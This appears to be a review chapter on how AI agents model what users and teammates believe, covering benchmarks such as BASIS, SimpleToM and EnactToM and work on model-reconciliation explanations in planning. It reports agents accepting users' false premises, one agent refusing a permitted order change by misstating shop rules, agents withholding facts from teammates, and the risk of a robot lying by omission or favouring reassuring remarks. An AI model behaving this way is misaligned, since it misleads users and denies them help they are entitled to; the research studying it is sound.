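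The predictions are rather weak, scoring 0.61 where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, although the test includes only the cases where the model was most confident and turned out to be right. When the researchers used such predictions to tell a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, when to ask, its score rose to 54 per cent. This test favours the remedy, because the test questions were selected using a predictor of the same kind.

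These results all come from older models, such as GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 3 per cent figure for Claude Code is from 2026, which suggests that newer agents still seldom ask, though a coding agent has less need to because it can often find the answer in the files.

An agent can also ask a clarifying question without addressing a false belief. If a programmer wrongly thinks a package is missing, for example, the agent may ask which version to install without noticing that the package is already there. Agents did this kind of thing in the 16 sessions where they accepted the user's framing.

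### Requests that rest on a false premise

Every request in Ruan and colleagues' BASIS benchmark is based on a mistake, like the programmer's request to reinstall a package that is already there. They took problems from existing collections and had a language model turn each into a scenario that specifies the real situation, what the user can see of it, what the user wrongly believes, and a short request that would make sense if the user were right. Of the 390 scenarios, 120 are about personal preferences, 100 about education, 100 about software and 70 about culture.

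In one of the culture scenarios, a home cook making Chinese hot pot asks for help dissolving sesame paste in a large pot of boiling water. The cook thinks the paste is a concentrated stock, but it is a dipping sauce. InternLM, a weaker model, suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to help the paste blend in. GPT-5 explained that the paste was not a soup base and suggested keeping it for dipping. The researchers call InternLM's error "premise-blind repair" because its advice might solve the problem the cook described but wouldn't produce a proper hot pot.

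Each scenario also includes a simulated ten-turn history in which the user repeatedly acts on the false belief and fails. For example, the cook turns up the heat, stirs harder and adds soy sauce.

Six models took the test under two conditions. In the separate condition, each model gave the user's belief, the user's background and a solution in three separate calls, and the call for the solution did not mention beliefs. In the guided condition, a single call instructed the model to work out the user's belief and background and use them in its solution. A judge model then marked each answer against a checklist of yes-or-no items. The table shows the percentage of solution items each model satisfied, averaged over the four subject areas.

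| Model | Asked only for a solution | Guided to consider beliefs | Guided, with ten turns of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

Without any history, the guided prompt improved solutions in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and subject. The exceptions were Qwen3.5-9B on software, where the solution score went from 9.4 to 9.3, and Claude Sonnet 5 on preferences, where it fell from 31.9 to 27.5 even though the model identified the user's belief better (up from 39.4 to 45.8).

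These were recent models, but the researchers did not test the newer GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so current agents may do better.

### Why the guided prompt helps

Ruan and colleagues also tried the standard instruction to reason step by step, to check whether the guided prompt works simply because it makes a model think for longer. The standard instruction barely helped. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 26.0 with that instruction, compared with 24.4 when asked only for a solution and 37.5 with the guided prompt. Qwen3.8-27B scored 20.7, compared with 19.6 and 31.2.

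Another possibility is that asking a model to work out what the user believes hints that the belief is wrong, which it always is in this benchmark. The researchers didn't compare the guided prompt with a plain instruction to check the request for mistakes. If the plain instruction worked equally well, the models would need a reminder to be sceptical more than a theory of mind.

A control experiment tested whether the content of the belief matters. The researchers gave models either the correct description of the user's belief and background or one from another scenario. Correct descriptions generally improved the solutions, and mismatched ones lowered the average score of every model tested, so the models use such descriptions when given them. But a misleading description would probably harm even a model that seldom thinks about beliefs on its own, so the experiment provides little evidence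 about how much models rely on their own inferences.

History helped much more than the prompt did. With ten turns of history, GPT-5.6-Sol's guided score rose from 37.5 to 68.4. Some of this improvement must come from learning about the world rather than the user, because the failed attempts are also clues to what is really wrong. For example, the model can learn something about sesame paste from the fact that it won't dissolve after ten minutes of stirring. On preferences, the same model's solution score rose by 49 points and its belief score by only 25.

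The researchers tested histories only together with the guided prompt. An ordinary request with the same history might have done nearly as well, and real agents usually have some history.

### Training a model to consider beliefs

Ruan and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning on 6,522 similar examples. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. The score here was

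r = 0.1 r_format + 0.25 r_belief + 0.25 r_profile + 0.4 r_solution

where r_format rewards the right layout and the other terms match the three things the benchmark measures. With ten turns of history, the model's average solution score rose from 31.6 to 41.1. The training examples covered software, education and preferences but not culture, and the score on culture still rose by 9 points, so the model had learned something that carried over to a new subject.

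In one software scenario, a developer finds that a web application can connect to its database but a command-line tool cannot. The developer thinks the tool misreads the locations of the security certificates and asks for the locations to be written out in full. The untrained model accepted this guess. The trained model correctly found that the certificate settings never reached the tool, and recommended passing them on. The researchers chose this case for its clear contrast, so it isn't a typical result. They also don't report results for a model trained only to give good solutions, which would have shown whether rewarding correct beliefs made any difference.

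### What the BASIS scores can't settle

The low scores without history partly reflect the design. The researchers told the program that wrote the scenarios to make each initial observation fit both the truth and the user's mistake. The model then has one reply to solve the problem and can't inspect anything. In the missing-package case, a real agent could list the Python environments in a few seconds. A sensible reply that proposes to look before acting might satisfy few items on a checklist written around the right diagnosis.

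The simulated users are also unusually stubborn. They were instructed to keep their belief and try harder when something failed, whereas a real programmer might read the next error message and change their mind. On average, a language-model checker rated the realism of the histories just above 4 out of 5 and human raters rated it just under 4, but these ratings don't measure how often such users turn up in practice.

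Qwen3.8-27B judged the answers and was also one of the six models tested. It agreed with human markers on 83 to 87 per cent of a sample of 300 answers, and it ranked itself fourth when models were asked only for a solution, so it didn't obviously favour itself. Small differences are less reliable, such as its lead of less than one point over Gemini with ten turns of history.

The most serious limit is that the user is wrong in every test case, so a model that doubted every request would not be penalized. MindHelper, the household-robot test, at least included scenes in which the right response was to do nothing.

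### Stating a belief and acting on it

A model can correctly identify what someone believes and still fail to use that information. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of crisps has mould inside, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked models whether Mary knows about the mould and whether she will pay for the crisps or report them. They also told the models that she paid and asked whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

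| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2 | 23.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 93.5 | 35.3 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0 | 40.6 | 22.3 |

These models usually recognised that Mary couldn't know about the mould, but still predicted that she would report it. Like the youngest children in the Sally test, they based this prediction on their own knowledge of the story (M_A) rather than on hers.

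Larger models did better, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were all still at least 30 points worse at predicting behaviour than at judging awareness. The exception was o1-preview, which reasons before it answers and predicted behaviour correctly 84 per cent of the time. GPT-5 can also reason first, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference. None of these models is current, and the newest dates from 2025.

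The gap matters for assistance, since an assistant that expected Mary to report the mould would see no reason to warn her.

Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in action using a benchmark called *EnactToM*. Two or more agents share a simulated house, but each can enter only some of the rooms, holds private information and can send only a few messages. One agent might know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only another can reach it. The researchers recorded whether the agents completed each task, then asked each agent what another one knew, for both a standard set of tasks and a harder set. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

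| Model | Standard: tasks completed | Standard: belief questions right | Hard: tasks completed | Hard: belief questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

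On the hard tasks, the agents could often say what their partners knew but almost never completed the tasks, and no model completed the same task in all three runs. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report a partner's beliefs without being able to use them.

The standard tasks don't support this, because five of the seven models completed those tasks at least as often as they answered the belief questions correctly. The same models were tested on both sets, so the belief questions in the hard set must have been easier for them. The program that wrote the tasks had seen examples that existing models had failed to complete, and the hard set used more of these examples. Choosing tasks this way lowers completion rates without lowering scores on the belief questions, so it would widen the gap by itself. Completion rates are also hard to compare with belief-question scores because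 completing a task requires many correct steps. Some runs for Kimi, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek were missing and counted as failures.

The researchers' analysis of individual failures is more convincing. They had rejected any task that agents couldn't finish when every agent had all the information, so the remaining difficulty should come mostly from divided information. In 37 of the 40 failed attempts they examined, agents failed in some way to keep track of what others knew or could do. In seven, an agent held back a fact until its partner had acted on a wrong guess. In eight, an agent did its part but never told the teammate who needed to know. In other attempts, agents repeatedly asked a partner to act in a room it couldn't enter, or used up their messages on the wrong recipient.

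The kitchen assistant's most dangerous mistake is to assume that the other party knows what it knows. An agent makes the same mistake when it doesn't tell the other party which cabinet to use because it already knows. GPT-5.4 and the other models in this test are no longer the newest. Later models coordinate much better with strangers in *Overcooked*, so they may also do better on the hard tasks here.

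### Keeping track of what teammates know

One remedy is to make agents write down what their partners believe. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*, describe a system of this kind called CoBel-World. Its agents store beliefs in a fixed format at two levels:

- Alice BELIEVES Bob HOLDS banana
- Alice BELIEVES (Bob BELIEVES apple IN bedroom)

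The agents first agree on a set of rules about the task. Each agent then updates its own beliefs from what it sees and hears, and uses its partner's messages to update its record of the partner's beliefs. It predicts how both sets of beliefs will change, plans its own actions and predicts the partner's plan. It then looks for facts that only one of them knows and for plans that clash, such as both searching the same room, and sends a message only if it finds a problem.

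The researchers tested this with pairs of agents that search a simulated house and carry objects to a target location. The table shows the percentage of objects delivered by these agents and by two earlier systems that exchange messages according to a fixed scheme.

| Underlying language model | CoELA | CaPo | CoBel-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.7 | 79.4 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.2 | 64.6 | 84.6 |
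| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.9 | 57.1 | 79.7 |

On this and another household benchmark, CoBel-World reduced communication by 64 to 79 per cent and improved efficiency by 4 to 28 per cent compared with the strongest earlier system. Both results are what one would expect if the agents knew which facts their partners were missing. GPT-4o gained the least and did well without the system, so explicit records may help today's stronger models less.

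One weakness of the design is that an agent updates its record of a partner's beliefs from messages but not from the partner's actions. If Bob silently walks to an empty room to look for the apple, Alice could infer that he has a false belief, as the inverse planners did with people, but the update rule ignores his movements. She would find out only if he said something or her own prediction happened to be right. The design is therefore likely to have trouble with a partner who doesn't know that a fact is worth mentioning. The language model also writes the belief entries, and a wrong entry could cause errors in every later step.

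Ruan and colleagues tried the much simpler method of asking agents, in a paragraph added to the prompt, to consider what the others know. They used two existing tests of teamwork. In HiddenBench, three or four agents each hold part of the evidence about a question, discuss it for eight rounds and then choose an answer. The score measures their success at reaching the right answer. In AgentWebBench, one agent answers a question by consulting others, each of which can search only its own website. The answer is scored by how closely its wording matches the correct answer.

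| Model | HiddenBench, ordinary prompt | HiddenBench, with added paragraph | AgentWebBench, ordinary prompt | AgentWebBench, with added instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67.4 | 75.3 | 29.6 | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.5 | 79.2 | 41.6 | 45.9 |

The improvements are consistent, but there are only 65 HiddenBench tasks and 53 AgentWebBench questions, and the added text gave practical guidance as well as mentioning beliefs. In HiddenBench it advised agents to share evidence, ask targeted questions and separate what others had observed from what they had concluded. In AgentWebBench it told the main agent that the website agents start afresh with every query and can't see the original question, which would help anyone write better queries. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same practical advice and mention other agents' beliefs to only one of them.

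### Trusting users too much

An assistant can also go wrong by adopting the user's beliefs as its own, which is the reverse of assuming that the user knows whatever the assistant knows. The assistant copies M_B into M_A, so it comes to share the user's mistaken belief about the world.

In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that failing to notice a user's mistaken belief was among GPT-5.4's recurring failures. Their program searches for user behaviour that makes an agent fail while the task remains solvable. It rewrites a description of a simulated user's behaviour, tests it, and keeps versions that lower the agent's success rate, unless too many of the failures come from users who invent facts or block the task. With the resulting users, GPT-5.4's success rate fell in all 12 settings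 tested, by 5.8 to 33.7 percentage points. The researchers repeated the search with six other agents, including Claude Sonnet 5. The median drop across all seven agents and four types of task was 22.9 points.

They then compared 139 failed conversations with successful ones in which GPT-5.4 handled the same tasks with a more forthcoming user. In some failures, the user described a device's state loosely, and the agent accepted the description even though it had a diagnostic tool that would have shown the real state. This tended to happen when users gave little information or did not correct the agent's wrong assumptions. Two human reviewers checked a separate sample of 150 failures, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers judged the user's behaviour acceptable in 148 and found a clear error by the agent in 143.

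These are real weaknesses, but the program searched for failures, so the results don't show how often agents trust users too much. Sometimes a vague answer from the user was enough to cause a failure, without a firm false belief, because the agent filled in the rest. In one programming task, GPT-5.4 asked a user about temperature units and the cut-offs for words like "cold" and "breezy". The user didn't know the units and gave only a general answer about the cut-offs. The agent then made up its own cut-offs, and its code failed the tests. Another simulated user gave the correct cut-offs when asked.

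### Doubting users who are right

Too much doubt would also be a problem, but there is far less evidence about it. Xie and colleagues describe some related failures, in which agents refused requests they could have carried out. One customer wanted a different laptop and a new delivery address on the same order. GPT-5.4 insisted that the shop's rules allowed only one of these changes, although it had made both for another simulated customer. However, the agent was wrong about the rules and had not mistaken a true belief of the customer's for a false one.

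The RIFTS models almost never asked needless questions, but this is unsurprising because they almost never asked any. In the coding sessions, the annotators recorded agents' responses only when the instruction was flawed, so it is unknown whether agents second-guessed any of the 53 sound instructions.

The rate at which an agent challenges sound requests matters because most requests are sound. Suppose 23 of every 100 requests contain a mistake, as in the coding sessions, and a more sceptical agent challenges 80 per cent of these. If it also challenges 20 per cent of the sound requests, it will raise about 18 justified objections and 15 needless ones. Nearly half of its objections would be needless, and users might start to ignore them. If it challenged only 5 per cent of the sound requests, about one objection in six would be needless. A benchmark in which every user is mistaken would give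 both agents the same score.

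## How can an explanation bring the two models together?

Sometimes an agent's plan is sound, but the other party objects to it because of a false belief, as when the person called the kitchen robot back from the right-hand cupboard. The robot could have prevented the objection by explaining that the cups had moved.

For a long time, planning programs explained their choices only in terms of their own model. This helps a listener who shares that model, as the program's developer might, but few other people share it. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposed fitting the explanation to the listener's model instead. The agent has a plan π that is optimal in its own model, M_A. The listener judges π by M_E, the model they believe the agent has. If another plan is better in M_E, the listener will wonder why the agent didn't choose it. The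 agent therefore looks for changes to M_E that make π optimal in that model too.

Each change an explanation makes to the listener's model, M_E, must bring it closer to the agent's model, M_A, either by adding a fact that M_A contains or by removing a belief that M_A lacks. Without this rule, the agent could make almost any plan look good by lying. An agent with a false belief can still pass it on to the listener.

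### A robot that takes the long way round

Suppose a delivery robot takes 9 steps to reach a loading bay through the main hall. The person who sent it expects it to take 5 steps through a side door, not knowing that the door is locked. They also believe that a dark corridor takes 7 steps when it takes 10, and that the robot's battery is half full when it is full, though half is enough for any of the routes. They have no reason to think the robot's map differs from theirs, so M_E is the same as M_B here.

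The table shows the length of each route in the person's model after the robot has told them various facts.

| What the robot tells them | Door | Corridor | Hall | Extra steps the hall seems to take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| The battery is full | 5 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| The corridor takes 10 steps | 5 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| The door is locked | Impossible | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| The door is locked and the corridor takes 10 steps | Impossible | 10 | 9 | 0 |

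If the robot mentions only the lock, the person will expect it to take the corridor. If it mentions only the corridor, they will still expect it to use the door. Once they know both facts, the hall is the shortest route in their model as well as the robot's. The battery makes no difference to any route, so the robot can leave it out.

An explanation is complete if it brings the last column to zero. In symbols, the condition is

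C(π, M_E′) = C\*(M_E′)

where M_E′ is the person's model after the explanation, C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The 2017 definition also counted anything that narrowed the gap as an explanation, so the lock alone would have qualified as an incomplete one. The fuller account by Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, requires the gap to close.

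A more specific question can have a shorter answer. If the person asks only why the robot didn't use the door, the robot need only say that the door is locked, because it has to show that its route is better than one alternative rather than every alternative.

### Keeping the explanation short

The robot could always give a complete explanation by listing every difference between the two models, including the battery. This takes almost no computing, but the list may be very long. The robot could instead mention only the differences that concern actions in its own plan. In the example, it would then mention no differences, because the person is right about the hall and wrong about the alternatives.

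Chakraborti and colleagues therefore look for the minimally complete explanation, the smallest set of changes that makes the plan optimal in the person's model. In the example, this explanation covers the lock and the corridor. Several sets can be equally small, and people may not find them equally helpful. Sreedharan and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people preferred explanations of an action's effects over logically equivalent explanations of its requirements.

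A short explanation can stop working when the person learns something else. Suppose the hall has a security gate and the robot carries a pass that opens it, but the person knows about neither. After hearing about the lock and the corridor, the person accepts the route. If they later learn about the gate but not the pass, they will think the robot can't get through the hall and should have taken the corridor.

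An explanation is monotonic if no further true fact can undo it in this way. The smallest monotonic explanation here consists of the lock, the corridor and the pass. The robot doesn't need to mention the gate, because learning about it won't make anyone who knows about the pass doubt the route. This guarantee covers only facts in the robot's model, so a false rumour that the hall has flooded could still make the person doubt the route.

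The minimally monotonic explanation doesn't always contain the minimally complete one. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a wheeled robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the body. A person who knows none of this will wonder why the robot tucks its arm. The minimally complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. But if the person then learns that moving also requires a lowered body, they will think the robot has forgotten a step. The minimally monotonic explanation is that moving requires a lowered body and that tucking the arm lowers it. A robot that gave the minimally complete explanation first and the minimally monotonic one later would tell the person three facts when two would have been enough.

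### Searching through possible models

To find the smallest complete explanation, a program starts from M_E and changes one fact at a time, trying smaller sets of changes before larger ones. After each change, it finds the best plan in the new model and checks whether the agent's plan is equally good. It gives priority to facts about actions in the agent's plan or in the plan the person currently expects. In the example, the person first expects the robot to use the door, so the program prioritizes the lock. Once they know about the lock, they expect the robot to use the corridor, so the program prioritizes the corridor's length. It never prioritizes the battery, because no action in these plans involves it.

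The search for a monotonic explanation starts from M_A and works in the other direction. The program looks for the largest set of facts that the agent can withhold while its plan stays optimal no matter how many of them the person later learns. The rest go into the explanation. If withholding a set of facts makes the plan look suboptimal, withholding any larger set that contains them cannot give a monotonic explanation, so the program can skip those larger sets. In four test problems with ten differences each, this reduced the number of models it had to check from 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

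Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on four problems in each of three standard planning domains. They created the person's model by randomly removing preconditions and effects from the correct model.

| Domain | Total differences | Smallest complete explanation | Smallest monotonic explanation | Seconds to find the complete one | Seconds to find the monotonic one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
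| BlocksWorld (stacking blocks) | 10 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 12–127 | 305–1,101 |
| Rover (collecting samples) | 10 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 13–105 | 2,018–3,801 |
| Logistics (delivering packages) | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 | 71–100 | 9–14 |

In BlocksWorld and Rover, the agent could leave out most of the differences, but in Logistics it had to mention nearly all of them. How much the method shortens an explanation therefore depends on how many of the person's mistakes affect the plan. Real people's mistakes may affect the plan more or less often than random deletions do.

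Computing time is a bigger problem. In another test, the researchers increased the number of differences from three to ten, and the time for the slowest problem rose from under 20 seconds to almost two hours. The program must solve a whole planning problem for each check, and the number of possible explanations doubles with every additional difference.

They also tried a quicker check, which accepts an explanation if it meets three conditions: the agent's plan now works, either that plan's cost has fallen or the person's expected plan no longer works, and every action in the agent's plan contributes something. This saved little time in two of the domains. In Logistics, it cut the time for two problems from about 100 seconds to 36, but the explanations must have been incomplete, because they had three facts and the smallest complete ones had five.

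### What explanations people give

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested these ideas on people in a simulated search of a damaged building, in an empirical study also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In the first part, 22 people played a robot inside the building. Each had a teammate whose map showed rubble in the wrong places, and had to justify 12 routes to that teammate by marking changes on the map. Twelve could mark as much as they liked, while the other ten had to use as little information as possible.

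The people with no limit on their explanations mostly marked every difference between the maps, while those who had to be brief mostly gave the smallest complete explanation. Very few people in either group mentioned only the differences along their own route. The researchers had expected even the first group to leave out irrelevant details. They suggest that people didn't bother to do so because the maps had few differences and there was no time pressure. People can evidently produce minimal explanations, but the researchers found no sign that they prefer to.

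The researchers had shown participants how to mark changes on a map, so the results aren't evidence that people would naturally explain a route this way. Most participants agreed that the changes were necessary, but fewer thought they were sufficient, and many added written comments. Some compared the lengths of different routes, which would help a teammate who can't easily work them out. Others argued against a route they thought the teammate had in mind.

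Some also left out facts that the teammate could discover by watching. If a robot drives through a passage that the map shows as blocked, anyone watching can conclude that the passage is clear. An explanation given afterwards can therefore be shorter than one given beforehand.

### What explanations people accept

In the second part, 27 people played a commander outside the building. They saw the robot's route on a map that might be out of date and had to decide whether it was the best route or merely one that worked. A correct answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and asking for an explanation used up 5. The researchers also warned of a 400-point penalty for approving an impossible route, although none of the routes was impossible.

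People who asked for an explanation received one of three kinds at random: every difference between the two models, the smallest complete set of differences, or an incomplete set. They mostly gave the right answer afterwards. Most also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and more than half strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

After a complete explanation, however, the right answer was always that the route was the best one, so a player who ignored the explanation and trusted the robot would also have been right. The incomplete explanations provide better evidence, because on a few maps they showed only that the route worked. People generally recognised this, which suggests that they were following the explanations and not just trusting the robot.

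The theory was less successful at predicting when people would want an explanation. It implies that they should ask whenever their own map shows a better route than the robot's, but in about 40 per cent of those cases they didn't. They also asked in about a third of the cases where the robot's route was already the best on their map. The researchers think people asked unnecessarily out of caution, which the scoring encouraged, and failed to ask at other times because the best route was hard to work out.

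Both results cast doubt on the method's assumption that people can find the optimal plan in their own model. If they can't, a formally complete explanation may still leave them unconvinced. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest allowing for people who accept any plan within some margin of optimal, but the agent must then know that margin.

### When to explain, and in what order

A robot doesn't have to explain its whole plan before it starts. Suppose the routes through the corridor and the hall begin the same way. The robot can mention the lock as it turns away from the side door, and the person will expect it to take the corridor. It doesn't need to mention the corridor's length until it is about to pass the corridor's entrance.

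Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) developed three versions of this approach in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*. In the strictest, everything the robot has done so far must match the plan the person would now expect, so a later fact can't make an earlier step look wrong. A more relaxed version considers only the next action, on the theory that busy people don't look back. The third allows for several optimal plans and requires the robot's steps so far to match the beginning of any one of them. To check this, a program finds the best plan in the person's model and the best plan that begins with the robot's steps. If the two are equally good, the robot doesn't need to explain anything.

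The researchers tested these versions online with a simulated Mars rover. Participants did not know that the rover's storage and memory were limited or that it had to calibrate its camera, so some of its actions would look odd without an explanation. They watched it perform 30 actions and judged whether each was questionable, while solving spatial puzzles. Two of the actions were random ones the researchers had inserted.

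| When the rover explained | Accuracy of people's judgements | Actions they questioned |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, before it started | 0.80 | 7.3 |
| In random parts, spread evenly through the task | 0.75 | 8.8 |
| When needed, matching all steps so far | 0.86 | 5.3 |
| When needed, matching only the next step | 0.85 | 5.3 |
| When needed, matching any cheapest plan | 0.87 | 4.9 |

Splitting the explanation at random was worse than giving it all at once, so the advantage came from giving each part at the right moment. People also reported less mental effort overall with the well-timed explanations.

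People who heard the well-timed explanations raised fewer objections to sound actions but were about as likely as the others to catch the real faults, so the explanations don't seem to have just made them less critical. The table can't show this, because it covers only the 94 of 150 participants who spotted both random actions. But the researchers had assigned 30 people to each condition, and between 18 and 20 in each spotted both.

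The order of the facts may also matter. *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Amy, who suggests a trip to outlet shops. Monica tells her that the car is ready, then that the rain will stop soon, and finally that the shops are closed for a holiday. The first two facts encourage a plan that the third makes impossible.

In one study, researchers asked people to provide explanations and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the order in which people prefer facts to be presented. In a scavenger hunt, these preferences depended strongly on how each fact changed the listener's plan. This suggests that people revise their expectations as they listen. A second experiment, in an escape room, supported this. Explanations in the preferred order also led to better performance and less mental effort than two alternatives.

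The best order isn't always obvious, as the delivery robot example shows. If the robot mentions the lock first, the person stops expecting it to use the door and expects the corridor, then the hall. If it mentions the corridor first, they keep expecting the door until they hear about the lock, then switch straight to the hall. They change their mind only once, but the remark about the corridor will seem irrelevant at first. A robot that explains as it goes has to mention the lock first, because it turns away from the door before it reaches the corridor.

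### What if the agent is wrong about the listener?

The main objection to model reconciliation is that the agent has to know M_E. The 2017 paper assumes that the agent knows this model and that it is in the same planning language as the agent's. In practice, an agent has only an estimate of M_E, and a wrong estimate can cause the failure that the explanation is meant to prevent.

Suppose the delivery robot wrongly thinks the person knows how long the corridor takes. It will mention only the lock, because it estimates that this is enough to make the hall the best route in the person's model. The explanation therefore leaves the person's false belief about the corridor uncorrected, and they will wonder why the robot doesn't go that way.

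The evidence so far doesn't show how often this happens. In the computing tests, the program had the person's exact model, and in the user studies, the researchers had drawn both maps. They defend this choice by pointing out that a rescue team starts with a shared blueprint, so the robot knows what the commander's map shows. But this is true only until the commander hears about the damage from someone else.

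*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the assumption unrealistic for robots that help people with disabilities, because users would have to spell out everything they believe. It instead uses a language model to predict the difference between the two models. Researchers have also tried to relax the assumption within the original framework by giving explanations that suit several possible listeners at once, asking questions, learning from people's reactions and using probabilities.

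### Explaining to every possible listener

An agent that is unsure what someone believes can look for an explanation that works for every model the person might have. Sreedharan and colleagues represent these possible models by marking some facts in the person's model as uncertain. With k uncertain facts there are 2ᵏ possible models, so four uncertain facts give 16.

Suppose the robot is 80 per cent sure that the person has heard about the lock and certain that they are wrong about the corridor. If it mentions only the corridor, the explanation will work with probability 0.8. Sreedharan and colleagues call this probability the explanation's robustness. If the robot also mentions the lock, the robustness rises to 1, although the person has probably heard about the lock already.

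A program can find such an explanation without checking every possible model separately. It builds two versions of the person's model, setting every uncertain fact to make the goal as easy to reach as possible in one and as hard as possible in the other. If the agent's plan works in the hardest version, it works in every possible model, and if no other plan is better in the easiest version, none is better in any of the models. With 16 possible models, this method took 292 seconds on average, compared with 936 for finding an explanation for each model in turn.

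The same method can produce one explanation for several people with different beliefs. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that both this version and the original approach are limited to optimal plans in classical planning, where actions always have their expected effects.

The more important limit is that the person's real model has to be among those the robot considers. Sreedharan and colleagues made sure of this in their tests. But if the robot assumes that the person knows how long the corridor takes, every model in its set will contain that assumption, and the explanation will fail as before. The robot can guard against this by treating more facts as uncertain, but its explanations will get longer. In the extreme case, it would have to tell the person everything that might affect the plan.

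### Asking before explaining

A robot can avoid telling people what they already know by asking them first. Before justifying its route through a damaged building, it might ask the commander whether they know that a certain passage has collapsed. If they do, the route may already be the best one in their model, in which case the robot doesn't need to explain it. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a search for choosing in advance which questions the robot will ask and what it will say after each answer.

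They compared this with the method that explains to every possible listener at once, using 30 problems with three uncertain facts each. Averaging their results shows that questions reduced the number of facts the person had to hear from 3.7 to 3.0. But the robot also asked 1.6 questions, so the total of questions and facts rose from 3.7 to 4.6. Asking therefore saves the person from hearing redundant facts but doesn't save them time.

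Another version builds an explanation from guesses about what the person believes, then checks those guesses with the person. It found its first explanation within 30 seconds on every problem, while the other two methods sometimes took almost half an hour. However, its explanations were often longer.

The robot's questions bring in new evidence, which a larger set of possible models can't do, but the robot asks only about facts it has marked as uncertain. The person's questions are more useful for finding an error the robot hasn't thought of. If the person asks "Why not the corridor?", the robot can infer that they think the corridor is shorter than the hall, even if it had assumed the opposite. Sreedharan and colleagues mention research that uses such counter-proposals to estimate what a person believes. This approach can repair a failed explanation, but only if the person asks, and people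 in the user study often didn't ask when they were expected to.

Asking also makes it easier for the robot to leave a convenient false belief uncorrected. If it learned that the person thinks the corridor is closed, it would have no reason to correct them, because that belief makes the hall look like the best route. The person might later take a long detour to avoid the open corridor. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that exploiting what people don't know can amount to lying by omission.

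### Learning from people's reactions

Some researchers have dropped the explicit model of the listener. In work that Sreedharan and colleagues describe briefly, a system learns by interacting with people which explanations they want. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) has a chapter on acquiring models of people that covers this approach and the simpler option of starting with a prototypical user.

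A system that learns this way doesn't have to represent every belief correctly, which helps when nobody can write those beliefs down. But it learns how people typically react, so a listener with an unusual false belief will still get the usual explanation. If the system learns to say whatever leads people to accept a plan, it may also come to favour reassuring remarks over informative ones. Testing whether people can predict the robot's next step would be a better measure of whether their models had become more accurate.

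### Explanations with probabilities

Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, give each statement in the listener's model a weight instead of marking it as known or uncertain. A possible state of affairs ω then has the probability

P(ω) ∝ exp(sum of the weights of the statements that are true in ω)

A single statement with a weight of 2 has a probability of e²/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.88, and a weight of 5 raises this to 0.993.

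Under this approach, a good explanation has to be believable as well as relevant. One of the abstract examples fits the delivery robot. Suppose the robot tells the person that the door is locked and that a locked door means a detour. If the person accepts both statements, they will be certain that the robot needs a detour. But they also believe that the building is open and that nobody locks the door while the building is open, each with a weight of 2. They therefore give the robot's two statements a joint probability of only about 0.10. The robot should also tell them that their rule about locking the door is wrong, which raises the probability to 0.5.

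An explanation in this framework must therefore add facts that make the conclusion more probable and remove old beliefs that make those facts less probable. The original method also removes false beliefs, but it assumes that people accept whatever the agent tells them. Vasileiou and colleagues at least represent the possibility that a true statement will sound implausible.

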